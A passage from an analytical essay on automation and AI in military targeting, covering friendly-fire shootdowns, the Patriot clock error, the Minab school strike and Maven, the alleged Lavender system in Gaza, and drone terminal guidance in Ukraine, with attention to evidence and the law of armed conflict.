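The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that operators should make the firing decisions, but is less hopeful about the result. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require, and people are bad at staying alert for hours to intervene in one critical minute. The Army has since added oversight and taught crews to question the system's labels, though in 2017 Hawley still thought their training was too short.

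### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

More than two decades later, the US Navy shot down one of its own jets over the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of tanker ships had cut their planned joint training from ten days to two. Gettysburg also took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

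The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The times in this table come from Marine Corps Times and are in Coordinated Universal Time. In the Red Sea, it was already 22 December when the ship fired.

| Time (21 December, UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 17:00 | The planned strikes on Yemen begin. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, stops working. |
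| Later that night | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain is surprised and raises concerns. |
| Before 23:25 | The jets head back to the carrier. A new watch takes over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew control its weapons. A helicopter lands on the cruiser, which has to reduce its radar coverage. The radar on the group's surveillance aircraft develops a fault. |
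| 23:25 | The first of two missiles is in the air. A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile. A voice on the radio says: "Stop shooting at us." |
| By 23:26 | Gettysburg has fired at two jets. The first crew eject and the missile destroys their aircraft. The second missile passes one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. |
| Until about 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

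Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several symptoms, including outdated information on the display. Such faults can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown because the display still appears to work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new watch did not know about the malfunction and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

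The investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported that the investigators also criticised crew members for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. This over-reliance is close to automation bias.

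U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up insistently when something looks wrong. The paragraph giving these causes doesn't mention the IFF fault. Yet one Navy official told reporters that the problem with integrating IFF existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident.

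Before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on people who knew about parts of the event, so his claims carry less weight than the official findings. Eyer wrote that one operator did receive a friendly IFF reply from the jet. By his account, the radar detected the jet again after the helicopter landing, and an operator labelled it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

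Eyer also claimed that one program had been holding up IFF replies, aircraft position messages and reports of radar emissions, and that nobody had told the crew about these faults. If so, one faulty program could disable three checks on a jet's identity that had looked independent. According to Eyer, the ships that night also had orders to shoot at anything they could not positively identify as friendly. Under such orders, a crew could fire on a friendly aircraft because a fault in their own ship had kept them from receiving its messages.

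The investigators knew the outcome, so clues that seem obvious in their report may have been hard to notice amid real missile alarms. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the IFF problem was widespread, so other crews presumably also had poor IFF data but did not shoot down a friendly jet. An inquiry into one ship can establish what went wrong there but not how much each failure raised the risk. To estimate that, the Navy would need equally detailed records of nights without such an accident.

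### The Patriot clock and the South African gun

Some accidents come from machine faults that operators had little chance of catching. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 people. This was the opposite of an accidental firing. The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

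The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register, which made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. The error in the clock therefore grew with every tick:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

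A Scud travels at roughly 1,700 metres per second, so it covers more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds. After detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would be next and searched only a small region around that point. After 100 hours of operation, that region was in the wrong place, so the radar found nothing there and the battery did not fire.

The prediction needed only the difference between two times, so equal errors in both should nearly have cancelled out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot deal with fast missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the old error no longer cancelled out.

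Patriot's designers had not expected it to run for such long periods, and tests lasting a few hours might never have revealed the problem. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the system lost accuracy after eight hours. The Army wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but the Army had not told crews how often to do it. Even with an accurate clock, the battery might have missed the Scud. According to The Register, later estimates put Patriot's success rate against Scuds in that war at 5 to 10 per cent, though the rate remains disputed.

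The South African accident was an unintended discharge. During an exercise at Lohatlha on 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of its safe arc and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The gun could operate under computer control, and journalists initially suspected a software fault. The case still appears in articles about killer robots, but the military inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical failure, a small sheared pin.

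A physical stop that keeps the barrels pointing down the range would protect the neighbouring crews whether the fault was in a pin or in the software, as long as the stop itself did not fail.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so each step leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one creates new ways for faults to combine. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

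The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory closely. Commanders had put the launchers on standby as a safety measure after the first accident. But the system was in automatic mode, so an order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire.

High-reliability theory began with a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied organisations that had run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and flight operations on American aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to habits that other organisations could learn. Staff train constantly, treat small failures as warnings and check one another's work. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can make the decision, whatever their rank.

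Gettysburg lacked most of these habits. Its crews had trained too little with the strike group, faults had gone unreported for weeks, and people who had doubts did not press them. The case is still awkward for the theory, because the accident happened in a carrier strike group, the kind of organisation its proponents had held up as a model. Gettysburg is also an Aegis ship, and in his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, had contrasted the Navy's careful Aegis crews with the Patriot crews of 2003.

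Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that good habits lapse when an organisation stops practising them, and that two days of joint training were too few. That is plausible, but if every accident is taken as proof that the organisation was not highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. Perrow's supporters can likewise dismiss any system's clean record by saying that the system has not run for long enough. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so a few cases cannot decide between them.

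Investigations can show which remedy might have worked. Perrow distinguished accidents in which several failures interact unexpectedly from those that follow directly from the failure of one component, and the South African gun accident seems to belong in the second group. High-reliability theory better explains the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, because the main weaknesses were known and people could have corrected them. Identification friend-or-foe (IFF) systems had performed poorly in exercises before 2003, and tests had exposed Patriot's classification errors. Perrow's theory best fits Patriot's 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18, because few people would have guessed that an order to ready the launchers would cause the system to fire.

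The time available to a crew also matters. The investigators thought Gettysburg's strike group had enough time to prevent the accident, so a more insistent colleague could have made a difference. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a crew facing a ballistic missile may have less. Good habits help less when there is less time to act on them. This is a reason to worry about using AI to speed up the decision to fire. The same software could reduce the danger if it detected an attack earlier and the crew used the extra time to check that the attack was real.

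### Friendly fire over Kuwait and Hormuz

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces accidentally shot down three American F-15E fighter jets. A piloted Kuwaiti jet reportedly shot them down, rather than a Patriot battery, although Kuwait owns Patriot systems and Iranian missiles and drones were a threat in the area. If so, this was one of many cases in which people misidentified aircraft without an automated system choosing the target. In 1994, for example, two American F-15 pilots saw two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people.

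These cases show that a friendly-fire incident is not by itself evidence against automation, though they do not excuse Patriot's failures. A fair comparison would require the rates at which human crews and machines shoot down friendly aircraft and miss real attacks in similar conditions, which accident inquiries cannot provide.

American investigators are also examining whether the US shot down its own F-16, which went down in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. An uncrewed boat rescued the pilot. According to a New York Times report relayed in La Jornada Net's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán*, one leading theory is that a second F-16 was aiming at an Iranian cruise missile and locked on to the first jet by mistake, and that the first may have been trying to shoot down the same missile. An American official told CNN that near misses had been common in the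 strait because pilots have to fly close to incoming drones and missiles to stop them.

The evidence so far is indirect. American intelligence detected no flashes on the ground and intercepted communications in which Iranian officials asked who had shot the jet down, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. Iran's military command blamed another American F-16, though it has an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States. Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* still described the incident as under investigation on 6 December. CNN's reporting indicated that officials had not ruled out Iranian fire or a mechanical failure.

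## What is known from Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in which the F-16 went down over Hormuz, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in error in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its inquiry, so outsiders know less about Minab than about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Most of what they know comes from anonymous officials, satellite pictures and UN investigators who could not enter Iran. The evidence about AI in Gaza also comes largely from anonymous sources, and much of the evidence from Ukraine comes from people who make or buy the drones.

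### How a school stayed on the target list

The fullest account of Minab is a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg's reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, as well as more than two dozen other people who gave background on the case or on targeting in general. The officials had seen unpublished evidence, but they spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. They believed that no single decision caused the strike.

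The school building had changed use before the strike. Satellite pictures from 2013 show it inside the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Lidovky.cz's *USA se dopustily válečných zločinů a Írán zločinů proti lidskosti, míní OSN*. In pictures from 2016, a fence separates the two and the school has its own entrance. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base. The building work seems to have ended by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In pictures from December 2025, dozens of children are playing in the yard.

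American targeting records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and written a note about them as early as 2019, more than six years before the strike. But the note was in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting, so the people choosing targets would not see it.

In February 2026, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was preparing an attack meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other possible targets. Maven, which began as the image-recognition project described earlier, now combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff with tasks ranging from targeting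 to command. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

Staff used to take hours to prepare such a list, which includes judging how each target serves the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that much of that work took several minutes with Maven. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

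A review of the risk to civilians might have caught the mistake. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map the civilians around a target and suggest ways to attack it with less risk to them. Their review was optional but had become routine. Defense Secretary Hegseth later cut many of these teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. None of their members looked at the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had chosen not to involve them. The team might still have missed the school, but it would have had a reason to look for one.

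Two Tomahawks then struck the building and its grounds. Local authorities said at least 156 people were killed, including 120 children, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Livingstone gave an earlier figure of at least 168 deaths, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

### What the software contributed

The Minab strike was a mistaken engagement in which the missiles worked properly, much like the hypothetical strike on the farmyard where a rocket launcher had once stood. It was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because a Tomahawk aimed at a building flies to coordinates people have given it, and Maven is a decision-support system.

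The table lists the failures that the officials described. The last two columns are an interpretation of their account, not a Pentagon finding.

| Failure | Part played by AI | Rule it touched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody corrected the site's classification after the school separated from the base. | none | Precautions: verifying the target |
| The 2019 note sat in an unconnected system. | none | Precautions: verifying the target |
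| Staff did hours of list work in minutes. | Maven made it possible, and commanders chose the pace. | Precautions, if the pace squeezed out feasible checks |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. | People relied on the software for a check that its maker says was not its job. | Precautions: verifying the target |
| No civilian-harm team reviewed the site. | none | Precautions, and the estimate of harm that proportionality needs |
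| The missiles hit a school. | indirect | Distinction and the ban on indiscriminate attacks |

Proportionality mattered little here. If planners believed the building was a military facility, they would have had no reason to count schoolchildren in the expected civilian harm. With a better formula for weighing harm against advantage, they would still have relied on the same false belief. Once the building is recognised as an ordinary school, the law forbids attacking it, whatever the advantage.

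Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to expect things that the contracts do not promise.

Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint about over-reliance can both be true, because a program can do everything its contract requires while its users rely on it for something else. This looks like what Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call an error of omission, since some people at Centcom seem to have trusted the absence of a label, whereas the Patriot crews trusted labels that appeared on their screens.

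Both sides have reasons to favor their own account. Officials may find it easier to blame a habit of trusting software than to name the colleagues who left a record uncorrected, and Palantir has a large business with the Pentagon to protect. But a later change to Maven supports the officials. Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Los Angeles Times reporters that the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, it was technically possible to build the check that staff had imagined, and Minab was not the only questionable entry.

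AI did not create the false record, and staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same entry. Officials traced the error to old information, not a misread image, so Maven's modest scores at recognising tanks in trials have little to do with it. The software probably contributed mainly through speed, by removing hours of work in which someone might have opened a recent picture of the site. Commanders could have spent those hours checking targets, so the fault lies at least as much in how they used the time as in the software.

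Maven had been used in combat for some time by then. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to find targets for more than 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore said that people checked the software's suggestions at every step. Centcom had also tried software that recommended an order of attack or the best weapon, and found that it frequently did worse than people. Moore gave no error rate for the targets, and one cannot be calculated from the number of strikes.

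### The UN mission's finding and the American position

The UN Human Rights Council has a fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of three independent experts. Its September 2026 report covers the war and the Iranian government's killing of protesters the previous winter. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) is a transcript of the debate on the report. In it, the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite pictures, videos, photographs and 75 documents from the Iranian government, with help from experts. Iran did not let the mission into the country, and many witnesses were afraid to come forward. Hossain said the findings captured only part of what had happened.

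These sources are good evidence about the school but weak evidence about what American planners knew. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no sign of military use. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or the attack on the base next door. KBC reported that the mission cited survivors who said the building was struck twice. The Pentagon officials' account of a wrongly classified target fits these findings well. However, the two accounts are not fully independent, because the mission relied partly on press reports of a preliminary American inquiry when it attributed the strike to the United States. It also noted that no other party to the conflict has Tomahawks.

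The mission found that American forces had not taken every practicable step to confirm that the building was a lawful target, the Los Angeles Times reported. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, in The Business Times, quotes the mission as saying that failing to update the databases and confirm the target was more than negligence, and that the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court would need, and the mission has no power to bring a case.

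The finding on verification is the stronger of the two. The law asks for what is feasible, and ordinary commercial satellite pictures showed the wall, the separate entrance and the playground. The site was a fixed building that had looked like this for years, so nobody had to identify it in seconds, as the crew facing the Tornado did. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war. A government can reply that delay might have cost it surprise, which has real military value, but a look at one recent picture per target would have cost little. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets need about 83 hours of work, which ten analysts could finish in just over a day. (A thorough review would take much longer.)

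Recklessness is harder to establish, because it depends on what particular people were aware of. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the site had changed but may have had no part in the attack. Those who approved the target may not have known, and if they honestly thought that Maven would flag old information, their mistake looks more like negligence. But a commander who approves hundreds of targets, knowing that some of the records are years old and that the civilian-harm team has been left out, could well be aware of a substantial risk without knowing which target it concerns. The mission attributed the awareness to "the US" as a whole, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was aware of the risk.

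The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March President Trump suggested that Iran might have hit the school, saying that "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said that its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict. None of these statements addresses whether the target was properly verified. Probably nobody meant to hit a school, but Article 57 is largely meant for attacks in which nobody intends to harm civilians.

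### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Minab involved one bad entry on a list of buildings. The most serious allegation about Gaza is that Israel used software to list people, and that commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong.

The journalist Yuval Abraham made the allegation in *'Lavender'* (2024), an article for +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been involved in using AI for targeting spoke to him anonymously. They could describe the software, their orders and their routine, but were poorly placed to know what happened after every strike. Outsiders cannot check most of what they said against documents.

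According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population to give each person a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known militants to identify people with similar features, such as being in a messaging group with a militant or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommended buildings as targets.

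The alleged error rate of 10 per cent comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and examined them by hand. They judged that 90 per cent belonged to an armed group, and the army then approved wide use of the list. After that, officers said, they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

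The sample came from people the system had already marked, so the 90 per cent is the system's precision. If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. Even a classifier with a low false-positive rate could make this many errors. Gaza had very roughly half a million civilian men, so wrongly marking 3,700 of them would be a rate of about 0.7 per cent, lower than the 1 per cent in the first rocket-launcher example.

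Chance in the sampling hardly matters. With 300 people in the sample, the true figure would probably lie between about 86 and 93 per cent. Other problems are more serious:

- The checkers may have relied on some of the same intelligence as the software, in which case they would have repeated some of its mistakes.
- The size of the list changed as the army moved the score at which a person counted as a militant. One officer told Abraham that the numbers depended on where one set the bar, so a precision measured at one setting says little about a lower one.
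- Being affiliated with an armed group is not always enough to make someone a lawful target. Officers said that the software sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of militants.
- The check did not test whether the marked person would be the one in the building. Militants passed phones to relatives, and some strikes hit a family home when the intended target was elsewhere.

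The Israeli army rejected much of this. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that the target meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

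Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier description from inside the army. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian also reported, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of a group and finds others. This supports the claim that such a tool existed, but not the claims about 20-second checks or the sample. The army's rule that analysts must examine each target independently could also be real but mean little in practice if officers spent only 20 seconds on each name, a rate of 180 an hour.

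The officers' other main claim, that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, has better support. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (New York Times, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, and said it had followed the law.

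That permission may have mattered more than Lavender's errors. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the intended man and five bystanders (an invented number), and ten of the men were wrongly identified. The strikes kill 510 civilians, 500 bystanders and the ten misidentified men. A perfect classifier would have prevented the ten wrong strikes and saved 60 of those people. The other 450 would still have died in strikes on real militants, and whether those strikes were lawful would depend on proportionality. A fixed allowance of 20 deaths also does not account for a particular militant's value as a target on a particular day, a weakness that the two strikes on the bridge also exposed in Arkin's table.

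### Drones that steer the last few hundred metres

In Ukraine, AI is mostly used after a person has chosen the target. The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, flown by a pilot who sees through its camera using goggles. The pilot controls it by radio, and the link is most likely to fail as the drone drops towards a vehicle, because trees and hills block the signal and jamming is strongest near the target.

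Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last part of its flight, even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot first marks the target on the screen, usually from within a few hundred metres but sometimes from further away. A small computer on the drone stores what that patch of the picture looks like. In each new frame, it finds the closest match, measures how far the match is from the centre and adjusts the motors to bring it back. It repeats this many times a second until impact.

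Under the American directive such a drone is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the individual target. In Sari's terms, a person does the legal characterisation and the machine finishes the individuation by tracking the object that the person chose. The autonomous phase is short. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a soldier has far less time to surrender, or a civilian to appear, than with a weapon that loiters for hours. But if the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack even after seeing a reason to.

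The best public figures on hit rates come from people close to the Ukrainian armed forces. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, gave estimates to Reuters in October 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, studied the front for *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

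| Source | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makarchuk | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | around 80%, as a prediction |
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% reach their target | no figure |
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% |

According to Bondar, a unit that once needed eight or nine drones for a target could need only one or two with guidance. Guidance plausibly helps, because it removes a well-understood cause of failure, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The estimates without guidance run from 10 to 50 per cent, so the improvement could be less than twofold or as much as eightfold. Units that get new equipment first may also have better pilots, and nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it. Watling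 and Reynolds found that this happened with most FPV drones that hit an armoured vehicle.

These rates also don't show whether the target was lawful, which is the most important question in law. If a pilot mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the drone hits it, the strike still counts as a hit. Guidance could add other errors, for instance if smoke hides the marked vehicle and the tracker switches to a similar one beside it. There is no public count of such errors. Drones destroy much of the evidence, and neither army has a reason to publish its mistakes.

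Far more is known about attacks on civilians by drones flown by people. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian short-range drones had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson since July 2024. It examined hundreds of videos, many posted by Russian military units, and interviewed victims and witnesses. The pilots could see the people they were chasing on live video, and the commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to crimes against humanity.

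Even less evidence is available about weapons that choose their own targets. The description of the Russian V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which examined captured drones. Wreckage can show that a drone carries a camera and a powerful processor, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a person chose the target on a given flight.

Both armies can also defeat jamming by controlling the drone through a long, thin optical fibre that it unreels as it flies. The pilot keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, so it cannot replace terminal guidance everywhere. But where a fibre link would work just as well and civilians are nearby, the duty to take feasible precautions seems to favour it.

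### The disputed case from Libya

Articles on autonomous weapons often say that one first hunted people in Libya in March 2020, a claim that comes from a 2021 report by the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had pursued retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

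The report did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets, or explain how the panel knew which mode the drone was in. The head of STM, the Turkish manufacturer, said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. The panel may have been describing the drone's capabilities rather than its actions. Without flight records or a witness from the unit that launched the drone, the episode cannot count as a confirmed autonomous attack on people.

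### Precision against volume

Supporters of these weapons argue that their greater accuracy spares civilians. An FPV drone carries a kilogram or two of explosive and can hit one vehicle, whereas artillery may need many shells and scatters them over the neighbourhood. Software can also check facts that tired people overlook, as Maven's new function reportedly does. If an army is going to attack anyway, fewer and smaller explosions in the right place are better.

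The opposing argument is that software can lower the error rate and still lead to more attacks on wrong targets, if it lets an army attack much more often. An army that makes 100 strikes with an error rate of 4 per cent hits four wrong targets. If software cuts the rate to 1 per cent but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, the army hits ten. Errors increase whenever the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

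In Gaza, the number of targets may have grown by a very large factor. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, said in an interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new target machine produced 100 a day. If the machine kept up that pace all year, the error rate would have to fall 730-fold to keep the yearly number of bad targets the same. This comparison overstates the software's effect, because it sets a wartime pace against an annual total that included quiet years.

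The risk to civilians depends largely on whether the software replaces attacks or adds to them. In Ukraine, terminal guidance seems mostly to replace drones that would have missed. Its users usually aim at military equipment near the front, where relatively few civilians remain, so the argument that precision protects civilians is strongest there. In Gaza, former officers told Abraham that the army used to run out of targets and that automation solved this problem. If so, the software added attacks in one of the most crowded places in the world. The opening of the war on Iran seems closer to Gaza, because planners used the time Maven saved to prepare a very large attack quickly.

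Supporters can answer that more attacks early on may shorten a war and save lives overall. The war on Iran opened with more than 1,000 targets in a day and was still going on in December, but the wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine differ too much to show whether the supporters are right.

### Records that could settle it

Armed forces probably already hold records that could answer much of this question. For every strike, investigators would need to know whether software or a person first proposed the target, what score it had, when someone last checked the underlying information, how long the approver spent on it and what other evidence the approver looked at. They would also need the proposals that people rejected, because these show whether human approval catches any mistakes. Somebody outside the chain of command would then have to establish what each strike hit and whom it killed.

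With such records, investigators could compare strikes that began with software against similar ones that did not. If 2 per cent of ordinary strikes hit the wrong target and software halved that to 1 per cent, they would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to detect the difference reliably. That is too many for a journalist to reconstruct, but a country that can strike 1,000 targets in a day could easily supply them. Investigators would have to account for haste, since commanders may turn to software mainly when they are in a hurry, and the hurry itself could cause errors.

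The Pentagon could run an easier test for Minab. It could apply Maven's new checking function to the target list of 28 February, using only the information available that morning, and see whether it flags the school. The test would also show how many valid targets the function flags by mistake, which matters because staff who get too many false warnings will start to ignore them.

In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they meant to withhold the Minab report at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials had said for months that the inquiry was all but complete, but the 30 days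 would not begin as long as the Pentagon calls it ongoing.

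## How states have responded to accidental attacks

The missiles hit the school in Minab after the war had begun. Past accidents show how governments have responded when one country mistakenly struck another while the two were at peace, or close to war but not yet fighting.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were protecting tankers from Iranian attacks. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner almost immediately, and two missiles hit it seven minutes later.

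The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, like the Gettysburg, and its computers recorded its radar data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the tapes with the crew's reports.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | a steady climb to 13,500 feet | a descent towards the ship |
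| IFF reply | a civilian code only | a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | inside a civilian air corridor | a turn off the route to attack |
| Type of aircraft | nothing, because Aegis could not identify types | an F-14 |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the IFF query at the airport, and the equipment would keep querying that spot until someone moved it by hand, so it may have picked up a fighter on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Samuel Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the dark room, the flight's 27-minute delay, and the different time zones of Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

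The false descent is harder to explain. Medical experts told the investigators that a stressed operator who was already sure an F-14 was attacking may have perceived what he expected. Cox gives a more mechanical explanation, and both could be true. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. The old number went to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending. The investigation's timeline partly supports Cox's explanation, showing that a British ship reported 4474 as a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman about three minutes before the missiles hit.

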